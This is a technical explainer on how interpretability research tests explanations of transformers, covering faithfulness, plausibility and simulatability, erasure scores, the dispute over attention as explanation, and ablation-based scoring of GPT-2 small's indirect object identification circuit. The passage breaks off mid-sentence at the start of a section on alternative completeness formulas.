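# Faithfulness, plausibility and simulatability as tests of mechanistic explanations of transformers

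## What do faithfulness, plausibility and simulatability mean?

Interpretability research tries to explain why machine learning models produce the outputs they do. Researchers judge these explanations by three criteria. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the process by which the model reached its output. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people, whether or not it is faithful. Simulatability is how well someone who has the explanation can predict the model's outputs. Researchers developed these criteria mostly with single predictions in mind, such as a rejected loan application or a film review that a classifier called negative. Mechanistic interpretability, a newer line of work, instead explains a model by its internal parts. Most of it studies transformers, the type of neural network behind ChatGPT and Claude.

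### One answer and three explanations of it

GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, usually continues the prompt "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Why does it produce that name?

One kind of answer is a heat-map, a copy of the prompt in which some method has coloured each word by how much it mattered. Suppose it colours "Mary" and the second "John" brightly and leaves the rest pale. Another kind is a sentence from the model itself, such as "John is the one giving, so the drink goes to Mary." GPT-2 small would struggle to write that, but any current chatbot could. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) gives a third kind. It traces the behaviour to a circuit of 26 attention heads, which are small components that move information from one word's position to another's. Some of these heads detect that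 "John" occurs twice, others turn attention away from "John", and a last group copies the name that remains.

All three explanations sound reasonable, but each could be false of GPT-2 small. The colouring method might highlight names in every prompt, whatever the model computed. The sentence might be what a person would say about the prompt, with no connection to what happened inside the network. The 26 heads might seem to explain the behaviour neatly while other parts of the network do much of the computation. These are all doubts about faithfulness, which is separate from plausibility. Most readers would probably find the sentence the most convincing of the three, and few people outside the field could form any opinion of the circuit.

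To test simulatability, one could show people an explanation and a fresh prompt, say "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", and ask what GPT-2 small will output. The trouble is that anyone who speaks English will guess "John" with no explanation at all. So the test needs a baseline. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability, propose this score:

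$$P(\text{correct prediction} \mid \text{explanation}) - P(\text{correct prediction} \mid \text{no explanation})$$

On easy prompts the score has little room to rise above zero. The prompts worth testing are those where the model does something a reader would not expect, and there are some even here: *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) puts GPT-2 small's accuracy on this task at 79.7%. (Wang and colleagues found the right name ahead of the wrong one in 99.3% of cases. Presumably some other word often beats both names.)

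### Simulatability

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) complained that researchers called models interpretable without defining the term. He separated transparency, which concerns how a model works, from post-hoc explanation, which gives people useful information about a trained model without necessarily showing how it works. He used "simulatability" for transparency of the whole model at once. In the strict sense, a model is simulatable if a person could take the input and the model's parameters (the numbers set in training) and work through every calculation to the output in reasonable time. Lipton acknowledged that "reasonable" is vague, but thought human capacity is so limited that the range of meanings might span only several orders of magnitude. He concluded, contrary to common opinion, that linear models, rule lists and decision trees are not intrinsically interpretable,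 because any of them can be too large for a person to work through. GPT-2 small, with more than 100 million parameters, is far too large to meet this standard.

Lipton used "decomposability" for transparency of a model's parts, meaning that each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. Mechanistic interpretability is closer to this than to his simulatability, and his caution about decomposability also applies to it. In a linear model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also has inputs for old age, infancy and weak immunity. A part's meaning can depend on which other parts are present, and there is no obvious reason why attention heads would be an exception.

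Most researchers now use the meaning of simulatability from *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017), in which a person simulates the model from an explanation and doesn't need to follow the model's own calculations. In forward simulation, the person sees an explanation and an input and predicts the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. In counterfactual simulation, the person also sees the output and has to say what change would turn it into a particular different output. In the John and Mary example, the task might be to make GPT-2 small answer "John". The model-written sentence and the circuit both suggest making Mary the giver. The heat-map shows that the second "John" matters, which hints at where to make the change but not what to put there.

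Doshi-Velez and Kim placed both tasks on the middle level of a three-level scheme for evaluating explanations:

- **Application-grounded evaluation** uses real people on real tasks. If the system is meant to help doctors diagnose patients, then doctors diagnose patients with it.
- **Human-grounded evaluation** uses real people, often without special training, on simplified tasks. Besides the two kinds of simulation, it includes showing people pairs of explanations and asking which is better, which is more or less a measure of plausibility.
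- **Functionally-grounded evaluation** uses no people, only a formal stand-in for quality such as how few terms a model has.

They thought the last level, functionally-grounded evaluation, was most appropriate once experiments with people had already validated the kind of model in question. This condition matters for mechanistic interpretability because researchers there score explanations mostly by disabling parts of the model and measuring what changes. Such measurements are functionally grounded because they involve no human subjects. They can be good evidence about the model without showing that anyone understands the explanation.

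### Separating faithfulness from plausibility

Lipton had already recognized that an explanation could be plausible without being faithful. He discussed a game-playing system whose explanations came from a second model, trained on what human players had said about their own strategy. Such explanations "may not faithfully describe the agent's decisions, however plausible they appear". Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, made separating the two criteria a rule for research. They found that many researchers confused the criteria or didn't say which one they were testing. To show the harm this can do, they describe a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case here, because an implausible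 one would at least put the judge on guard.

They asked researchers to say explicitly which criterion they were evaluating, and added four prohibitions for anyone who evaluates faithfulness.

Tests of faithfulness should not rely on people's judgments of an explanation's quality. People cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful, because if they understood the model that well, they would not need an explanation. Their judgments reflect how convincing they find it.

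For a related reason, we can't test a heat-map's faithfulness by its overlap with human-provided "gold" labels, which mark the words that *should* decide the answer. An explanation has to cover the model's mistakes too. On the prompts where GPT-2 small fails to name Mary, a heat-map that matches the human labels is probably a bad account of what happened.

Researchers should also ask for proof when someone calls a model "inherently interpretable". Some people made this claim about attention weights, which set how much a network draws on each word, but later experiments cast doubt on it. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) attempts to provide such proof. It counts importance scores as faithful only if they predict, within a stated tolerance, what happens when someone intervenes on the model, and only if training has prepared the model for the altered states that the interventions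 create. Without that training, the model's reaction to those states may tell us little about how it normally works.

Finally, better performance by users is not evidence that an explanation is faithful. To show this, Jacovi and Goldberg invent a heat-map system that highlights random content words when the model's answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. On the John and Mary prompt, it might highlight "store" and "drink" for a right answer and the comma for a wrong one. Users would learn to trust the answer when the highlights look sensible, and they would do better at their task. Yet every heat-map would be false, since the system picked the highlighted words at random. This case is extreme, but Jacovi and Goldberg point out that any correlation between how plausible the explanations look and how often the model is right will help users to some degree.

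The same heat-map would also improve forward simulation, though Jacovi and Goldberg don't extend their example to it. A reader who saw a bright comma would correctly guess that GPT-2 small had made a mistake. They do mention forward simulation as a way to get at fidelity, which is how closely the outputs of a runnable explanation match the model's. When the explanation can't be run, a person predicts the model's outputs from it instead. This differs from asking the person for a rating, and it doesn't break the rule against human judgement. But if their invented system can pass this test, passing it doesn't establish faithfulness.

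### Faithfulness by degrees

Jacovi and Goldberg also objected to how their field used the criterion. Researchers treated faithfulness as a yes-or-no property, looked for a counterexample and found one. A counterexample can nearly always be found, because an explanation is an approximation that loses information and so will disagree with the model on some inputs. Jacovi and Goldberg called strict faithfulness a "unicorn". They wanted a way to say that a method is faithful *enough* to be useful, and they suggested two scales. The first measures faithfulness across models and tasks, since a method might be faithful for judging film reviews but not for answering questions. The second measures it across inputs, so that one could trust an explanation on a single input, or within some neighbourhood of similar inputs, without trusting the method everywhere. They left the exact measures to others,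 and noted that the tests then in use rested on three disputable assumptions.

The graded view suits the John and Mary circuit. Wang and colleagues built their test sentences from 15 templates, filling in names, places and objects at random. The circuit might describe GPT-2 small well on those sentences but poorly on sentences with three names.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a doctoral thesis (Sun, 2026), still uses the scheme. It evaluates highlighted words and model-written explanations for faithfulness, plausibility and utility, meaning whether the explanation helps someone reach a goal such as predicting the model's behavior. Sun stresses that nobody observes a model's decision process directly, so every measure of faithfulness is a proxy. In Sun's experiments on written step-by-step reasoning, training a model to score higher on one proxy did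 not reliably raise its score on others.

A year after their first paper's advice, then as now, one might suppose that a faithful explanation is at least safe to read.

An explanation can meet the usual standard of faithfulness and still omit information the model may have used. In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, Jacovi and Goldberg studied classifiers with two components, one that selects words from a text and one that classifies the text from those words alone. The selected words count as a faithful explanation by the usual standard because the second component sees nothing else. But the pattern of selection can also convey the answer, for instance if selecting words near the start means "positive" and selecting words near the end means "negative". Jacovi and Goldberg trained a separate network on the pattern without the words. For one such system, on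 film reviews, this network reached 69% accuracy, against 50% for guessing. This doesn't prove that the system used the pattern, but nothing ruled that out, and a reader looking at the selected words would not suspect it.

Certain neural networks assemble a graph of named building blocks and then run it. Some researchers had called these graphs unfaithful when a block did not do what its name suggested. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that the graph does describe the computation, but the block's name misleads the reader about it. Wang and colleagues call the heads that copy the remaining name "Name Mover Heads", and names like this in a circuit could also mislead readers.

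### The parts of a transformer

A transformer first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. This vector is the starting value of the token's residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself. Every layer reads from it and adds a result back. Each layer has attention heads, which move information from one token's stream to another's, and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron), which works on each token's stream separately. GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 heads each, 144 in total.

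Leaving out some rescaling steps, the residual stream after layer $\ell$ is a plain sum:

$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} (a_k + m_k)$$

Here $h_0$ is the starting vector, $a_k$ is the combined output of the attention heads in layer $k$, and $m_k$ is the output of that layer's MLP. A part's activations are the numbers it outputs on a given input. After the last layer, the model converts the stream at the final token into logits, one raw score for each token in its vocabulary, and computes probabilities from them. The gap between two tokens' logits determines the ratio of their probabilities. Wang and colleagues measured an average gap of 3.56 between the right name and the wrong one, and a gap of that size makes "Mary" about $e^{3.56} \approx 35$ times as probable as "John".

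Since the parts pass information by adding to a shared stream, researchers can draw the model as a graph, with parts as nodes and the flow of information between them as edges. A circuit is a subset of these nodes and edges that is said to carry out a task. The nodes can be heads, MLPs or features, which are directions in activation space that researchers treat as single units of meaning and usually find with a learned dictionary. To test whether a part matters, researchers ablate it by replacing its activation with an uninformative value, such as zero or an average, and see how the output changes.

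### What a circuit claims that a heat-map does not

Barez and colleagues count an analysis as mechanistic if it deals with the model's internals and uses interventions to show cause and effect. A heat-map of the input does neither. Our heat-map marks "Mary" and the second "John" as important, but GPT-2 small might have excluded the name that occurs twice, or it might have excluded whichever name stands just before "gave". Both procedures give "Mary", and both could produce the same heat-map. Someone who proposes the circuit has to choose between them and say which heads carry it out. The proposal could also be proved wrong by an intervention, because it predicts that if the signal that "John" is repeated is removed, the heads that copy a name should start to attend to the wrong one.

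The two also differ in scope. Lipton warned that a heat-map of an image holds only for that image, and that moving a single pixel may give a very different map. Wang and colleagues meant their circuit to cover every sentence their templates can generate. (Other researchers do draw circuits for one prompt at a time.)

Researchers made these three criteria for explanations of single predictions, and none of them fits claims about a model's internal parts easily. Jacovi and Goldberg used "faithfulness" for whether an explanation reflects the model's reasoning process, but Wang and colleagues used it for whether a circuit performs the task as well as the whole model, which is a question about outputs. Simulatability gets harder as circuits grow, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, warns that a faithful circuit can be too large to understand. Plausibility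 becomes an issue again as soon as somebody describes a part in words. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) examine a method that translates an activation into English and then tries to rebuild the activation from the English. They argue that a good reconstruction shows that the text is enough to identify the activation, but the text could still be wrong about what the activation does.

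## How was faithfulness tested before circuits, and what did the tests assume?

Before researchers looked for circuits, they mostly tested the faithfulness of an explanation by deleting words from the input, which is called an erasure test. If a heat map marks certain words as the reason for a prediction, deleting those words should change the prediction, and keeping only those words should preserve it. Circuit researchers now run much the same test on a model's internal parts, so their work shares some of the erasure test's assumptions.

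### Erasure tests

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, turned the idea into two scores. ERASER is a benchmark of seven collections of texts in which people have marked the passages that support the right answer. Suppose a classifier $m$ reads a text $x$ and predicts class $j$ with probability $m(x)_j$, and an explanation picks out a set of words $r$. Then:

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x)_j - m(x \setminus r)_j$$

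$$\text{sufficiency} = m(x)_j - m(r)_j$$

Comprehensiveness measures how far the probability falls when the highlighted words are deleted. A large fall is good because it means the words mattered. Sufficiency measures the fall when only the highlighted words are kept. Here a small fall is good so, confusingly, a low sufficiency score means the words are sufficient. Either score can be negative. Negative comprehensiveness means the model became more confident without the words it supposedly relied on.

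Take the invented review "Brilliant, superb and never dull", and suppose a classifier gives it a 0.95 probability of being positive. One explanation highlights "brilliant" and another highlights "never". With made-up but reasonable probabilities, they might score as follows:

| Highlighted word | Probability without it | Comprehensiveness | Probability with it alone | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
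| brilliant | 0.93 | 0.02 | 0.92 | 0.03 |
| never | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.55 |

"Never" scores higher on comprehensiveness, because deleting it leaves a review that calls the film dull. Deleting "brilliant" barely changes the verdict, since "superb" is still there, but "brilliant" scores higher on sufficiency because one word of praise is enough for a positive verdict.

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, show that the two scores can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. They find the same conflict between each of these scores and infidelity, which compares the changes predicted by a set of importance values with the changes that occur. They attribute the conflict to ambiguity about what highlighting a word means. It could mean that the prediction depends on the word or that the word is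 enough to support the prediction, and each score tests only one of these claims. They think the explanation's purpose has to determine which claim to test. For a rejected loan applicant who wants to know what to improve, dependence probably matters more.

Many methods give every word an importance value rather than picking out a set. For these, DeYoung and colleagues delete or keep the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 percent of words and average the results. They also score a random ordering as a baseline, because deleting half a text at random also affects the prediction. On film reviews, comprehensiveness was 0.058 for the random ordering, 0.129 for attention weights, and 0.187 for LIME, which runs the model on many altered copies of a text and fits a simple model to the outputs. Yet attention weights agreed better than LIME with the words that people had marked (0.417 against 0.280, where 1 is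 perfect). On a fact-checking dataset, the comprehensiveness of attention weights was 0.037, barely better than the random ordering's 0.034. These results measure the gap between plausibility and faithfulness, though LIME may have an unfair advantage because it computes its values from altered texts, which is close to what the test measures.

### The dispute over attention maps

Researchers were already arguing about attention weights by then. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) studied recurrent networks, an older design that reads a text word by word. These networks had a single attention layer, which gave each word a weight before the network made its prediction. One network gave a film review a score of 0.01, meaning almost certainly negative, and its attention map emphasised "waste". Jain and Wallace kept everything else in the network fixed and searched for weights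 that differed as much as possible from the originals but left the output nearly unchanged. They found a set that emphasised "was" and still produced 0.01. They argued that "waste" and "was" can't both be responsible, so it is misleading to present either map as the reason.

They found alternatives like this for a large share of texts in most of their datasets. The exception was detecting diabetes in hospital records, where changing the attention weights for diabetic patients did change the output, perhaps because a few words are enough to identify the disease. Attention weights also correlated only weakly with the effect of deleting words one at a time, at about 0.3 on film reviews.

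Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that no trained model had produced the alternative weights. A network's attention weights come from parts trained jointly with the rest of the network, but Jain and Wallace had cut that link and chosen weights freely for each text. The network had to combine the words of a film review, 179 on average, into one number, so it's unsurprising that many sets of weights lead to the same number. Wiegreffe and Pinter also objected that an attention map can be *an* explanation without being the only one.

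Wiegreffe and Pinter thought a fair challenge required training a whole rival model to match the original's predictions while attending to different words. They partly succeeded. On film reviews the rival was as accurate as the original and had clearly different attention, though the difference was less extreme than in Jain and Wallace's examples. They then tested different sets of attention weights in a simpler network that looks at each word in isolation. On film reviews it scored 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with a rival model's weights. On one medical dataset, however, the rival's weights worked just as well as the original ones. The original weights evidently carry information about which words matter, but that doesn't prove that the original network used the words accordingly. Wiegreffe and Pinter conceded that their rival models should worry anyone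 who wants the one true account of a prediction.

The dispute was still not fully settled in 2024. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) notes that both sides had relied mainly on experiments. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (Naim and Asher, 2024) argues that later formal arguments against attention as explanation are incorrect.

Jacovi and Goldberg explain the disagreement by what each side took for granted. These are the three assumptions they found beneath the tests of the time:

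- The model assumption: two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process.
- The prediction assumption: on similar inputs, a model makes similar decisions if and only if its reasoning is similar.
- The linearity assumption: some parts of the input matter more than others, and each part contributes independently of the rest.

On their reading, Jain and Wallace used the prediction assumption, since they looked for different explanations of the same decision on a single text. Wiegreffe and Pinter relied more on the model assumption, so they wanted a second model.

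### Do models that predict alike reason alike?

The model assumption makes fidelity look like a test of faithfulness. If a small decision tree imitates a neural network and makes the same decision on 95 of 100 loan applications, the tree has a fidelity of 95%. If the model assumption holds, a perfect match would prove that the tree and the network use the same reasoning process.

Mechanistic interpretability starts from the opposite view, that a model's outputs don't reveal its mechanism. If they did, there would be little reason to look inside the model. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) write in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* that two models can behave identically although one computes its answers soundly and the other relies on brittle shortcuts. They mention a well-known case in which models had to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Popular datasets for this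 task had regularities that let a model answer correctly after seeing only one of the two sentences. On such data, a model that compares the sentences and a model that ignores one of them could give many of the same answers.

The assumption holds in only one direction. Two models that run the same process on the same input will produce the same output, so a low fidelity score counts against an explanation, but a high score doesn't establish that the explanation is faithful.

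This also weakens Wiegreffe and Pinter's counterexamples. Their second model matched the first one's predictions but had a different attention map, which shows that at least one map is unfaithful only if the model assumption is true. Otherwise, the two networks may have worked differently, and each map could be accurate about its own network.

Researchers can run a circuit too, so the score they call its faithfulness is closer to fidelity. A good match is better evidence for a circuit than for the decision tree, because a circuit consists of the model's own parts with their trained weights, while the tree may share nothing with the network except its answers. Even so, the circuit's parts might reach the answer in a way they don't when the rest of the model is running.

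### Do similar inputs get similar reasoning?

Under the prediction assumption, a method is unfaithful if it gives different explanations for similar inputs with similar outputs. Two recent experiments on circuits suggest that this rule holds only in some cases.

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) gave language models a copying task. The model sees a sequence such as A B C D, then later A B C, and has to continue with D. They varied only how common the tokens were in the training data. An automatic search found 75 circuits in five models, and the circuits for rare and common tokens looked different. But connections that the search had found only for one kind of token also helped on the others, and in all but the smallest model a shared core recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The search also found different circuits when they repeated it on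 the same kind of token. The rule gives the correct result here, because the explanations differed even though the computation was apparently the same.

To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they also trained small transformers to copy after one cue and to answer from memory after another. The tests did distinguish the two mechanisms in these models.

In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) report the opposite situation. They traced a separate circuit for each prompt of the John and Mary kind. In GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into clusters that depended heavily on the order of the names. Attention heads received different signals in different clusters, which Franco and colleagues interpret as different mechanisms for finding the right name. So the model might reach the same answer by different means for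 the original prompt and for a version that begins "When Mary and John". If so, a method that gave one explanation for both would be unfaithful.

The two groups used different standards, however. Franco and colleagues looked at what makes each head attend where it does, while Makou and colleagues looked at whether one circuit can perform another's function. Two circuits could therefore differ by the first standard and still be interchangeable by the second.

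The prediction assumption still gives researchers a reason to investigate when similar prompts get different explanations, though the mismatch alone doesn't prove an error. They can run each circuit on the other's prompts, or swap activations between the prompts, to find out whether the difference affects the output.

### Do the parts contribute independently?

The linearity assumption fails even for the invented review. Deleting "brilliant" lowers the score by 0.02, and deleting "superb" would presumably lower it by about as much. Deleting both leaves "and never dull", which might score 0.70, a fall of 0.25. A method that rates words one at a time would treat both as unimportant.

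Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein tested something close to this in *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework* (2024). On tasks where a model must relate two texts, they compared explanations that rank single words with explanations that rank pairs of phrases. They deleted or kept the same number of words for both types. Phrase pairs did better on sufficiency, as expected if the relation between phrases carries part of the evidence, but single words did better on comprehensiveness.

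Redundancy inside the model causes the same trouble. An attention head averages values from different positions in the text, with weights that sum to 1. Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, give an example with weights 0.5, 0.5 and 0 and values 1, 1 and 0:

$$0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 1 + 0 \times 0 = 1$$

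Ablating the attention score behind the first weight moves that weight to the second position, which holds the same value, so the output is still 1. Ablating only the second score also leaves the output at 1. Ablating both moves the weight to the third position, and the output drops to 0. They compare this to a firing squad, an example from Judea Pearl's work on causation. Two soldiers shoot a prisoner and either shot would kill, so stopping one soldier makes no difference and each looks innocent when considered alone. Wang and colleagues found another kind of redundancy in the John and Mary task, where ablating the heads that normally copy the name causes backup heads to take over.

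Edin and colleagues point out that most methods for finding circuits still change one part at a time. Deleting a whole group at once is safer, but it only deals with redundancy inside the group. If the explanation is "brilliant" alone, deleting it leaves "superb" to support the prediction. The two erasure scores are then more useful together than either is alone, because an explanation that has found one of several redundant causes and missed the others should score well on sufficiency and poorly on comprehensiveness.

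### From deleting words to ablating parts

The old scores have close counterparts for circuits. Sufficiency corresponds to ablating everything outside the circuit. In the John and Mary example, one would ablate the 118 attention heads outside the circuit of 26 and see whether GPT-2 small still prefers "Mary". Comprehensiveness corresponds to ablating the circuit itself to see whether the preference disappears. *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models* (2024) uses nearly the same terms, calling a circuit sufficient if its heads alone preserve the model's performance and necessary if ablating them lowers that performance.

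The more common names are circuit faithfulness and circuit completeness. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), a perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1, because all of the performance survives without the complement, and a completeness of 0, because none survives without the circuit. (Some researchers use a different formula for completeness.)

*Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) concludes that the methods for finding important words and those for finding important parts of a model developed largely independently but share core techniques, such as changing something and measuring the effect, or estimating that effect from gradients. Edin and colleagues could therefore test one method on both problems. It did better than earlier gradient-based methods on comprehensiveness and sufficiency for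 words, and led a standard benchmark for finding circuits.

The analogy breaks down because a model, unlike a review, has no ready-made units to delete. Two rival heat-maps can be compared on the same words, but a model's internal parts depend on how the researcher divides it up. The units might be attention heads, single neurons, the connections between parts, or features found by training a separate network. Wang and colleagues described the John and Mary behaviour with 26 heads. Franco and colleagues, who treat each connection as a signal along particular directions in activation space, get circuits for the same task in the same model with an average of 85 nodes and 154 connections. Because the units differ, comparing the circuits' sizes would make little sense. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) lists six choices that go into an ablation test, including whether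 to ablate the circuit or its complement.

Both kinds of deletion can also put the model in conditions it did not meet in training. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, imagine a classifier trained to judge the sentiment of single words. To explain a prediction, someone replaces the word with a blank placeholder and compares the outputs. But the classifier never saw the placeholder in training, so its output there depends largely on chance factors such as its random initial weights. Hase and colleagues accept that the measured change is real, since removing the word did change the output. They object that people take the score to reflect what the model learned from data, when part of it reflects those chance factors.

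They suggest training the model on copies of its texts with most of the words removed, so that such inputs become normal for it. This lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 percentage points on six datasets. *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024) instead uses a second model to replace the important words with others that fit. For a version of Google's Gemma model trained to follow instructions, texts with erased or masked words often fell outside the normal range, while the rewritten texts stayed within it.

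Neither remedy carries over perfectly to internal parts. Retraining produces a different model from the one being explained, which is acceptable for a new model designed to be interpretable but not for GPT-2 small. The closest equivalent to rewriting a word is replacing an activation with its value on another prompt. The part really does produce that value, which may not be true of zero or an average, but the value may not fit the surrounding activations. Such a mismatch is harder to notice than a film review reduced to the word "never", because nobody can tell by looking at a list of 768 numbers whether GPT-2 small would ever produce it.

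## How do ablation tests score a circuit?

Wang and colleagues set the pattern for ablation tests of circuits when they tested their own circuit, the 26 attention heads they hold responsible for the John and Mary behaviour in GPT-2 small. They used three criteria, faithfulness, completeness and minimality, and computed each from the average logit difference between the right name and the wrong one. Later researchers kept these names but changed some of the formulas, so "completeness" may refer to different measures in different papers.

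### The circuit and its backup heads

Researchers call the task indirect object identification, or IOI, because Mary is the indirect object in "John gave a drink to Mary". A simple procedure solves it: find the names in the prompt, discard any name that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. Wang and colleagues argue that the circuit carries out this procedure, and they sort its heads into seven classes. (The S in "S-Inhibition" stands for the subject, here John.)

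| Class | Heads | Proposed role |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate Token Heads | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first and signal that the name is repeated |
| Previous Token Heads | 2 | Copy information about the first "John" to the token after it |
| Induction Heads | 4 | Use that copy to send the same signal as the Duplicate Token Heads |
| S-Inhibition Heads | 4 | Turn the Name Mover Heads' attention away from "John" |
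| Name Mover Heads | 3 | Attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output |
| Negative Name Mover Heads | 2 | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup Name Mover Heads | 8 | Copy the name if the Name Mover Heads stop working |

The researchers found the heads by working backwards from the output. For each head, they replaced its direct contribution to the output with the one it would have made on a prompt with three unrelated names, and held the other heads fixed. Doing this to any of three late heads lowered the logit difference a lot, and they named these the Name Mover Heads. They then made the same replacement on the connections into the Name Mover Heads, which identified the S-Inhibition Heads, and continued this way towards the input.

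Wang and colleagues found the backup heads unexpectedly, when they disabled all three Name Mover Heads at once to check that they had missed no copies. This should have severely hurt the model's performance, but the logit difference fell by only 5%. Heads that had contributed little before now copied the name, and one of the Negative Name Mover Heads began to help. Wang and colleagues added the eight strongest new contributors to the circuit, although not all of them behave like Name Mover Heads (one mostly attends to the first "John" and copies that). They guess that the redundancy comes from dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of a network, but did not test this.

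### What "disabling" means here

Wang and colleagues first tried setting a head's output to zero. The results were noisy, perhaps because later parts of the model rely on the head's usual output. They switched to mean ablation and replaced the output with its average over prompts that have the same template but three different names, such as "When Alice and Tom went to the store, Sarah gave a drink to". This average keeps the grammar of the sentence but has no information about a repeated name. An average over ordinary IOI prompts would have kept that information, since a name repeats in every one of them. (Other researchers have since re-tested the circuit with other kinds of ablation.)

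The ablation tests left every MLP running. Disabling any single MLP except the first did little harm, but disabling all of them after the first brought the logit difference down to −1.1, so the model gave the wrong name a higher logit than the right one. The circuit's scores are therefore for 26 heads plus every MLP in GPT-2 small. Wang and colleagues left the role of the MLPs to future work.

In the formulas below, $M$ is the whole model, $C$ is the circuit, and $F(C)$ is the average logit difference when everything outside $C$ is ablated. A backslash means removal, so $M \setminus K$ is the model with the parts in $K$ ablated.

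### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Circuit faithfulness compares the circuit with the model:

$$|F(M) - F(C)|$$

For the IOI circuit, the gap is 0.46, which is 13% of the model's score of 3.56, so Wang and colleagues say the circuit achieves 87% of the model's performance. Because $F$ is an average over prompts, the circuit could be too confident on some prompts and not confident enough on others, and these errors would cancel out in the gap.

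The backup heads reveal a bigger weakness. Suppose a circuit includes the Name Mover Heads but none of the backups. It may match the model perfectly well, until someone disables the Name Mover Heads. Then the circuit has nothing left to copy the name, while the model carries on almost as before. Circuit completeness therefore requires that the circuit and the model stay alike after the same damage. For every subset $K$ of the circuit, this gap should be small:

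$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, too many to test, so Wang and colleagues sampled them. The gaps were small for random subsets and when they removed one whole class of heads at a time. A greedy search, which adds one head at a time to $K$ to make the gap as large as possible, found gaps of up to 3.09. This is also 87% of 3.56, but here a high percentage is bad. The sets it found mix heads from several classes, for instance two Name Mover Heads with two Induction Heads and a Previous Token Head, and Wang and colleagues could not say what these sets imply about the missing parts.

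Minimality means that the circuit has no idle parts. For every head $v$ in the circuit, there should be some set $K$ of other heads for which this difference is large:

$$|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$$

The test removes the set $K$ first because redundancy can hide a head's contribution. A backup head makes little difference until the heads it backs up are gone. All 26 heads passed, but the threshold was low, at 1% of the original logit difference. One backup head passed because removing it lowered the logit difference from 0.45 to 0.41 once other name-copying heads were gone. A head can also pass if it hurts the circuit's performance. With one Negative Name Mover Head already gone, removing the other raised the circuit's logit difference from 3.13 to 4.07.

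Wang and colleagues also scored a "naive" circuit of 13 heads, which leaves out the backup and negative heads and a few others. Its faithfulness gap was 0.1, so on faithfulness alone it is better than the full circuit, and it is half the size. I would not read much into the smaller gap, since the naive circuit omits some heads that help and some that hurt, and their effects probably cancel in part. The naive circuit failed the completeness tests that used random subsets and whole classes, both of which the full circuit had passed. Under greedy search, though, the two circuits had similarly large gaps.

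### A worked example

Wang and colleagues explain completeness with a model that contains two interchangeable sub-circuits. Call them A and B, and suppose that either alone gives a logit difference of 4, both together also give 4, and the model without them gives 0.

The circuit that contains only A is perfectly faithful, with a faithfulness gap of $|4 - 4| = 0$. It is also minimal, because removing A lowers its score from 4 to 0. But when $K$ is A, the circuit has nothing left and scores 0, while the model still has B and scores 4. The completeness gap is therefore 4, which makes the circuit as incomplete as it could be.

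The circuit with both A and B also has a faithfulness gap of 0. Every completeness gap is 0 too, because the circuit and the model lose the same parts each time. Removing A alone changes nothing, so A looks unnecessary, but if $K$ is B, removing A as well takes the circuit from 4 to 0. The same is true of B, so the circuit is minimal.

If the model instead needs both A and B, either one alone gives a score of 0. A circuit with only A then has a faithfulness gap of 4, and A fails minimality because removing it leaves the score at 0.

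| Model | Circuit | Faithfulness gap | Largest completeness gap | Minimality score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | A | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Either is enough | A and B | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Both are needed | A | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Both are needed | A and B | 0 | 0 | 4 |

Faithfulness detects a missing part when the model needs both, but not when either is enough.

### The other completeness

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, used different formulas, which many researchers have since adopted. Their circuits consist mostly of features, which they found by training sparse autoencoders (networks that rewrite an activation as a sum of a few directions out of a large dictionary). The task was subject-verb agreement in a small model, Pythia-70M: after "The secretaries near the cars", the model should prefer "have" to "has". With $m$ for the average performance and $\emptyset$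 for the model with everything ablated, their two scores are:

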